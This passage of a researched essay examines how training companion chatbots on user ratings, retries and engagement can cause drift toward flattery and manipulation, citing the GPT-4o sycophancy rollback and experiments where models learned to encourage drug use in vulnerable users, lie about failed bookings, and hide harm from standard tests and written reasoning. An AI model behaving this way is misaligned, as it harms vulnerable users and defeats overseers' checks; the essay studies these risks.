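The main reward also had limits. In tests on user conversations, Meta's reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, but among real users the depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The new version also used far more emojis. The team concluded that it had pushed the chatbot into replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and afterwards kept that rate below 65 per cent. This protects the company against a drop in engagement. The team also filtered for safety and tracked needless refusals and preachy replies, but its reported metrics do not cover loneliness or how the chats affected users' lives.

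Nie and colleagues called the methods of Character.AI and Replika opaque. Character.AI, another large companion app, has disclosed more about how it may use chats than about how it does. Its August 2025 privacy policy covers chat communications, according to *Character.AI Privacy Policy* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause that lets the company use data "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models". The clause doesn't specify whether this training uses ratings, retries or time spent. In June 2026 Character.AI removed a link titled "About our Model Training" from the footer of its Safety Center, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), though the linked page may still exist.

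Training on chats is also common outside companion apps. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reported that all six AI developers in a Stanford study did this by default.

### Ratings, behaviour and payment compared

| Signal | What it captures | Who supplies it | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Approval of one reply | The minority who press a button | Flattery that users enjoy, and distress in people who never rate |
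| Implicit behaviour | Attention, such as replying, retrying or returning | Everyone who chats, and heavy users most of all | Compulsive use, and replies that provoke people into answering |
| Payment | Willingness to pay for the app or a feature | Subscribers | Harm to free users, and subscriptions that people keep because they feel unable to leave |

The same message can score well on user ratings and badly on user behaviour. Suppose a user says good night, the bot answers, "Sleep well," and the user puts the phone down. Chai's continuation label counts that answer as a failure, but on Meta's evidence it is quite likely to get a thumbs-up, because it comes at the end of the conversation. Neither signal measures whether the user slept. Training on continuation could encourage manipulative farewells, and training on thumbs-ups could encourage flattering ones.

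Retries are ambiguous in the same way as Replika's downvotes. One user may retry a reply because it was too sexual and another because it wasn't sexual enough. If the training data records both as zero, the reward model learns whichever complaint is more common in similar conversations.

None of these technical accounts lists payment as a training label. When a user subscribes after three months of chatting, the purchase doesn't show which reply prompted it. Payment instead influences what managers build and where they set limits. Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile by an investment-research firm, says that sustained engagement on the app often leads users to upgrade, because they reach the free version's limits or want premium features. If Replika's former head of AI is right about sexual content and subscriptions, payment affected that bot's behaviour without being used to train a reward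 model.

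## How training on approval changes a model

Luka trained its chatbot on replies that users had upvoted. If a company repeats this kind of training, small preferences among raters can grow into large changes in the model's behaviour, as a short calculation shows.

### The selection formula

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the current model gives reply $y$ to message $x$, where $x$ includes any earlier conversation and profile notes that the model receives. Let $u(x,y)$ be the chance that the user upvotes that reply. If engineers keep only the upvoted replies, each reply appears in the training set in proportion to $p$ times $u$. Fine-tuning pushes the model to give each reply the same share of its output as that reply has in the training set. With enough examples and enough training, the new model therefore tends towards

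$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,u(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,u(x,y')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible replies and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 5 per cent of a model's replies are flirtatious and the rest are neutral, and users upvote flirtatious replies 90 per cent of the time and neutral ones 70 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 rated replies, 50 are flirtatious and 45 of those get an upvote, while 950 are neutral and 665 of those get one. The 710 upvoted replies become the training set, and 45 of them, or 6.3 per cent, are flirtatious. If the engineers release the new model, collect votes on it and train again, the ratio of flirtatious to neutral replies grows by a factor of 9/7 each time.

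| Rounds of training | Flirtatious replies | Upvote ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 71.0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 16% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 39% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 89% | 87.8% |

This is an example of behavioural drift, a gradual change in what a deployed model tends to say, caused by repeated updates on data from its own use. It can happen without anyone at the company wanting a flirtatious bot. The first round raises the upvote ratio by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for an A/B test with 10,000 ratings on each side to detect. The engineers would see that users liked each version as much as the last one or slightly more.

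The numbers are illustrative. In his talk, Fedorenko described one such round, not ten, in which the model learned from another model's replies rather than its own. But he also said that having its own model would let the company keep improving it in line with users' requests and so make them happier, which suggests that Luka planned further rounds. Real training would also have a smaller effect than the formula predicts if engineers mixed in other data or stopped early.

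The formula assumes that users are equally likely to rate both kinds of reply. If they aren't, the number of upvotes matters more than the percentage. Suppose only half of the people who rate flirtation like it, but people rate it three times as often as small talk. Flirtation's share would still rise from 5 to about 10 per cent in one round, because a filter that keeps only upvotes ignores the downvotes.

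Selection also can't favour a reply that the model never gives, because that reply can't receive votes. Even a reply that starts at 0.1 per cent would reach only about 1.2 per cent after ten rounds at the rates above.

Reranking and RLHF have a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard result that ideal RLHF multiplies each reply's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies. If the reward is the logarithm of $u$, one RLHF run with $\beta$ set to 10 gives exactly the same model as ten rounds of filtering. A reranker can be just as strong. If it picks from ten candidates and always scores flirtation highest, a model that flirts 5 per cent of the time will send a flirtatious reply about 40 per cent of the time, because that is the chance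 that at least one candidate is flirtatious.

Shapira and colleagues proved that a behaviour becomes more common under such training exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's replies. They tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Whether optimising for a reward produces flattery therefore depends on what the raters rewarded.

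Shapira and colleagues also conjectured that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the answer, because people tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. Companion apps collect their ratings this way, but the researchers did not test the conjecture. Feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, though another researcher could not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's base models.

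### Heavy raters

The upvote rate in the formula is an average over ratings, and some users rate far more often than others. Suppose that 20 per cent of users supply 60 per cent of the ratings, so that on average they rate six times as often as the other users. Suppose also that these heavy raters like flirtation and most of the others don't.

| | Heavy raters | Other users | All ratings pooled | Each user counted equally |
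|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 20% | 80% | | |
| Share of ratings | 60% | 40% | | |
| Upvotes for flirtation | 95% | 30% | 69% | 43% |
| Upvotes for neutral replies | 60% | 80% | 68% | 76% |

Four users in five mostly vote against flirtation, but it still comes out slightly ahead when all the ratings are pooled. Over ten rounds, training on the pooled ratings would raise it from 5 to 5.7 per cent of replies, while counting each user equally would reduce it to about 0.02 per cent.

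The margin can widen if people leave. Suppose half of the other users dislike the flirtation enough to delete the app. Their group's votes fall by half, so the heavy raters now supply 75 per cent of all ratings, and flirtation leads by 79 to 65 per cent. Its upvote ratio rises by about ten points only because many of the people who disliked it have left. This example is also invented, and no public data show how ratings were distributed among Replika's users.

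A few raters can also deliberately have a large effect on a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users, who could only rate existing replies, was enough to make a model spread false information.

### When the model can tell users apart

So far the model has treated all users alike, but $p$ and $u$ both depend on $x$, which may reveal who is writing. If the heavy raters write in a recognisable way, or have chosen a romantic relationship setting, the model can learn to reply to them differently. With the same numbers, after ten rounds, flirtation would make up 84 per cent of replies to the heavy raters and almost none of the replies to everyone else.

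A model trained on approval can learn to flirt only with users who like it, which may be harmless personalisation. It is more worrying when users approve of responses that are bad for them. If the model can recognise users who upvote encouragement to drink, it learns to encourage drinking in exactly that group. This can happen even when the group is tiny, because other people's votes apply to different inputs and so don't restrain the model.

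Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate such targeting in language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more probable and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less probable. The next round began with the updated model.

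Unlike the filter Fedorenko described, KTO also learns from downvotes. This difference was probably not decisive, because in early experiments the researchers fine-tuned only on the best conversations and got similar results, although more slowly and less reliably.

They wrote about 128,000 opening situations with the help of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
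|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
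| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The same training also increased harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

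In these runs every simulated user was what the researchers called "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would rate a hard truth above false comfort, so they mixed gameable users with others. Background notes implied that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The independent users' simulated ratings did not reward harmful encouragement.

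Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect appeared to weaken little as the proportion of gameable users fell.

Because the notes made it almost obvious whom to target, Williams and colleagues also tried weaker cues, with half of the users gameable. In one run the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable and people who liked blue as not, and it did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another run the opening messages were identical, so the only clues came later in the conversation. The model then gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 per cent of conversations with the other users, whose votes had not encouraged such replies.

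### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first checked whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested another. The second checked whether it praised an argument, poem or solution more when the user said they liked it. The third measured how often it completed a sentence with toxic text. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The scores of the model trained with 2 per cent gameable users did not differ from the original's.

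A quiz question doesn't trigger the behaviour because it doesn't contain a confession of temptation or a note that the user is gullible. The researchers compared this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue is present. Finding the behaviour required inputs like those used in training, which outsiders usually don't have.

They also asked a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a gullible user who was struggling to stay off the drug, and justified this as a way to help him keep his job. When the researchers changed only the character traits in the notes, it warned him against a relapse. The written reasoning nearly always presented the reply as being for the user's own good, so a reviewer could not rely on it to reveal the harm. Such reasoning may also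 misdescribe how the model arrived at its reply.

The experiments show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. The simulated raters followed instructions to reward certain behaviour, the booking tool always failed, and harmful actions led to good moods later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues conceded that parts of this were unrealistic, but argued that feedback of this kind from a small minority of real users would be enough to cause the problem. They also noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This pattern is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that optimising for feedback caused the harm, because people are also more likely to confide in a companion app than in other software.

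### Later experiments

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model isn't told what a user wants. They used an existing training method in which a language model plays a user with a private goal, and the reward is a score for that user's mood at the end of the conversation. Of the method's 500 standard user profiles, 24.6 per cent describe a user who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 50 per cent and kept the rest of the method the same.

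The researchers tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong in a personal conflict. Other readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cleared 34 per cent of those posters. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

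After training, the model more often cleared posters who were at fault, even when they had asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong. Across the runs with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seekers, the share cleared rose by about 11 percentage points among people who made that request and 13 among people who made no request, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

One might guess that the model had lost the ability to judge fault. Zhang and colleagues checked this with two statistics from signal-detection theory:

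$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

Here $H$ is the rate at which the model clears people who are not at fault, $F$ is the rate at which it clears people who are, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and $c$ measures its bias against clearing anyone. The original model cleared 61 per cent of the blameless and 34 per cent of those at fault, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent lowered $c$ by about 0.46 and did not reduce $d'$. The model still distinguished between the two groups, but it was more likely to tell anyone that they were in the right.

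When the researchers stated the user's goal during training, the result resembled the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. The model told validation-seekers they were not at fault at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were, and became stricter with other users. The two projects suggest that a model develops a mild bad habit with everyone when users' preferences are hidden, but a stronger one aimed at the users who reward it when it can see those preferences. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy also missed the change in Zhang and colleagues' main models.

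Both projects relied on simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic and sought a relationship with the model more strongly from the start. They were also more sycophantic than the model, whereas real people were less so. Experiments with simulated users may therefore give wrong estimates of how fast such habits develop and how far they go.

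Evidence from real users supports parts of the mechanism. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that seemed likely to weaken users' control over their own judgments or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to do this had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Training on these ratings would make a model more likely to weaken users' control, though the finding doesn't show that a company had trained on them.

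In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained models to attract "Love" reactions and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The more weight they gave to predicted reactions in training, the more reactions the model received. The most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This fits Meta's finding that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, whereas a reward for longer chats would encourage the opposite behaviour.

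### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

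OpenAI had previously trained the model on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

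Adding a second training signal can weaken the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.66. If it has half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the thumbs-up data may still be useful for catching plain mistakes.

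Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the company had also just added to the training.

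On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations in one respect, because the users were real and the company linked their ratings to the fault. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The post reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal rather than the other changes. OpenAI also had an older version to restore, and enough users were paying attention that it noticed the problem within days. A slow drift over many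 small updates would have been harder to spot.

### Remedies and their limits

An obvious remedy is to remove harmful conversations before training, whatever their ratings. Williams and colleagues tried this, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge which conversations were harmful. They gave it a general definition of harm in one version, a written set of principles in another and a five-point scale in a third. In a fourth, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

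In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the judge could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most openly harmful conversations from the training set, but the model still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained. In the formula, a filter sets $u$ to zero for the replies it catches. If users most like the replies that only just pass the filter, training moves the model towards those replies.

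Mixing in safety data was less effective. Williams and colleagues added standard collections of good and bad answers to each round of training, up to 75 per cent of the data, but the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined. The models did score better on public safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

Engineers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs at its original level. In the flirtation example, this penalty would make an upvote rate of 90 per cent count as 70, which holds flirtation at 5 per cent of replies. They did not test the penalty in training, and they warned that it needs a reliable detector, because a model can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Zhang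 and colleagues tried other penalties, and their results varied between training runs. Under one penalty, agreement fell in one run and rose in another, so they did not recommend it.

Counting each user equally removes the advantage of heavy raters and would reverse the result in the example above. However, one careless vote from an occasional user can then outweigh many careful ones from a regular, and people who never vote still have no influence. The more serious problem remains if the model can recognise a group, because only that group's votes then affect how the model treats it. Equal counting also does not help if many users want something harmful. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users all rated equally often, and a quarter of them were still enough to lower the model's standards for everybody. The researchers suggested auditing the mix of users and adding some who reward being challenged,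 but they did not present this as a tested solution.

A company could instead train separate models for friends and romantic partners, so that one group's votes no longer affect the other's model. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with stated goals. It mostly protected people who had not asked for validation, with a small spillover of about 3 percentage points to at-fault posters who asked for honesty, but it gave validation-seekers almost unconditional agreement. Separating the models could likewise stop unwanted flirtation towards friends but make the partner model more extreme, including with people who chose that setting for affection rather than sex.

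Giving each user a separate model would increase the same risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning individual preferences, but concedes that a model that knows a person's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to them. Williams and colleagues also expected separate models for each user to worsen the effects they had found.

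The remaining proposal is to ask people later, or to ask them to reflect, instead of recording what they liked at the moment. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no test of the idea. Replika asks how a conversation made the user feel while the session is still under way, when a flattered user may still feel good.

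Judging whole conversations does not by itself stop training from making a model too agreeable. Zhang and colleagues replaced the mood score with a rating of the entire dialogue by a language model that was not told what the user wanted. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 per cent still increased agreement with at-fault people who had asked for honesty by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 under the mood score. The rated dialogues included the simulated user's pleased reactions, which probably influenced the ratings.

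A rating given a week later would escape some of that influence, but it is harder to train on. If a user says on Sunday that the week's conversations did him no good, the engineers have to work out which of several hundred replies to discourage. Even when Williams and colleagues trained on exchanges of at most ten turns, the training was too unstable to be informative. Most people who have deleted the app will not answer a later survey either, so the company would have to follow up with them separately or again learn mainly from those who stayed.

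## What is known about lonely users and their ratings

In their training experiments, Williams and colleagues decided which simulated users were vulnerable and what those users would approve of. On a real companion app, the danger depends on how many users are lonely, how the conversations affect them, and whether they approve of different replies from everyone else. Evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. An app could attract lonely people and comfort them, for example, while their ratings still trained its chatbot to give harmful replies.

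### How lonely companion users are

The main evidence about Replika's own users comes from a late-2021 survey of 1,006 students, reported in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). The researchers emailed random people from a list of the app's users, accepted adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and gave each a $20 gift card for a 40-to-60-minute questionnaire. On the De Jong Gierveld scale, a standard measure of loneliness, 90 per cent of the students counted as lonely, including 43 per cent who counted as severely or very severely lonely. Earlier studies had estimated that about 53 per cent of US college students were lonely.

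That gap is large, but Maples and colleagues surveyed only students who used Replika, and the 53 per cent comes from other research. A quarter of the Replika students lived outside the US, and people willing to spend an hour answering questions about a chatbot may not be typical of its users. The one-month minimum also excluded anyone who quickly gave up on the app. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness had drawn the students to Replika, and 90 per cent of the students reported medium to high social support.

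Thirty of the students, or 3 per cent, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They were no lonelier than the others but were more likely to report depression (23 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of the others). Their accounts are good evidence that some people valued the app in a crisis, but not of how many suicides it prevented, because nobody knows what these students would have done without it and the survey was unlikely to reach people whom the app had failed.

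App-store reviews also suggest that loneliness is a common reason for using Replika. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, used a language model to find mentions of loneliness in 19.5 per cent of about 14,400 Replika reviews, compared with 0.4 per cent of about 8,600 ChatGPT reviews. The difference partly reflects what each app is for, since Replika's marketing makes reviewers more likely to mention loneliness.

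More recent surveys describe a much broader group of users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults matched to the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion. None of this research compares users' loneliness with that of otherwise similar people who don't use companions. Replika's regular users are probably lonelier than average, but this has not been established.

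### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas and colleagues also recruited people from online survey sites for experiments with chatbots the team had built on OpenAI's models. In one experiment, each person spent 15 minutes on a single activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
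| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as much as another person did. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The groups were also small, partly because about half of the recruits were excluded for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they were included.

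A later experiment with 1,381 people suggests why the chatbot helped. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and an unemotional assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. A bot that could only do simple tasks such as unit conversion made no measurable difference. People scored the companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. Warm replies can evidently do some good, so a user who upvotes one may be accurately reporting that it made them feel better.

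It is less clear how long the relief lasts. In a week-long experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day while 362 others only reported their loneliness. The chatters' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after, and after a session they were about five points less lonely than the control group. But this compares people who have just had a conversation with people who haven't. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, about the same as or lower than the chatters' average before their sessions. These figures provide no evidence that the relief lasted until the next day.

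### Effects over weeks and months

Longer trials have been less encouraging. University of British Columbia researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the students in that group met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

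Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. It found no overall effect on loneliness among 183 participants over 21 days, though a trial of that size could miss a small one.

The two largest trials each lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatting is better than not chatting. Loneliness fell very slightly overall, but the researchers noted that holidays or the season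 could explain this.

The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients were -0.04 and -0.03 for the two voices compared with text, and 0.03 for personal topics compared with open-ended ones. These figures don't reflect random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent chatting, which differed between the groups.

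More worryingly, Fang and colleagues also found that people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to chat for longer. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, and his starting score would not reflect the breakup. The trial therefore shows that heavy use and loneliness go together, but not whether one causes the other.

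Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". They made the versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. After a month, people with the warmer versions had about the same emotional and social health as people with the colder ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, which included loneliness, and neither was statistically significant. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

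Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed people for much longer but did not run an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised coefficient of -0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (about 0.14 between time with others and well-being). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about -0.02. On this estimate, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route.

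The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy users may have withdrawn from people first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. It was also missing nearly two-thirds of the original participants. In a survey of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, companion use was instead associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people.

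Together, the trials provide evidence of brief relief, but not of lasting benefit or widespread harm. They provide little information about people who have used a companion for years, or about the few who are most at risk. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, similarly treats dependence as documented in some groups but not measured as an effect on whole populations.

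### Preference for flattering replies

The best evidence on what people reward comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute and read an AI reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions made the model treat some participants' behaviour as justified and others' as unjustified.

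In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model 6 to 9 per cent more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, flattery also made people 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore reward replies that make people less willing to repair a quarrel.

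The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery itself. The other version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and many people would give a lower rating to a chatbot that condemned them. A fairer test would compare flattery with a kind but honest answer.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether personality, age, gender or attitudes towards AI changed people's preference for flattery, and found no significant differences. They concluded that anyone can be susceptible. But they didn't list loneliness among the traits, so the experiments don't show whether lonely people like flattery more or less than others do.

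The closest thing to a comparison between lonely users and others again comes from the app-store reviews that De Freitas and colleagues studied. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.73 stars, against 3.96 for the rest. Chai showed a similar gap, at 4.32 against 3.56. ChatGPT reviews showed the gap too, so it isn't unique to companion apps. Users were rating the whole app rather than individual replies, and they may have mentioned loneliness because the app relieved it.

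None of these studies measured how lonely and less lonely users rate individual messages on a companion app, and possibly no public study has. Luka could probably have run such a study in late 2021. Maples and colleagues surveyed people from a list of Replika users while the app was collecting upvotes and downvotes, but they did not report comparing the loneliness scores with the votes.

Lonely people could have an outsized influence on a chatbot's training even if their tastes are ordinary. Heavy users can supply a disproportionate share of the training examples, and in Fang and colleagues' trial they were also lonelier on average. The training data will look the same whether chatting made them lonely or loneliness made them chat. However, Fang and colleagues studied ChatGPT, and nobody has published the same figures for a companion app's training data.

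### Why a rating can mislead about a person's interests

A user who rates a message can judge how it feels now, but not what a month of similar messages will do to them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot later. People never found the warmer versions more helpful.

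Participants stayed attached to the chatbots even as they enjoyed them less. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended. This increase was steeper with the warmer chatbots, though most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warmer chatbots also ended the trial with a wish for future AI companionship that was about 6 points stronger. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting more of it. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

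In most participants, liking and wanting moved in the same direction. For 45 per cent both rose, and for 18 per cent both fell. A rating is therefore a reasonable guide to many people's later feelings, but it can't be used to identify the users for whom it is misleading.

### The charge of paternalism

A defender of ratings can argue that it is paternalistic to distrust the ratings of lonely users. A company that ignored adults' upvotes because they scored as lonely on a questionnaire would be treating loneliness as poor judgement. These users also know the product better than the researchers who worry about it. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, people expected to feel lonelier after talking to a chatbot than they did, so outsiders may well underestimate what users get from it. An hour of comfort is worth something even if the user is just as lonely the next morning. Taking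 away a source of comfort can also hurt people, as Replika users' grief after the 2023 update showed.

This is a good argument against giving lonely people's votes less weight. No study described above shows that they judge replies any worse than other people do. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that everyone likes flattery, so distrusting ratings for that reason would mean distrusting everyone's.

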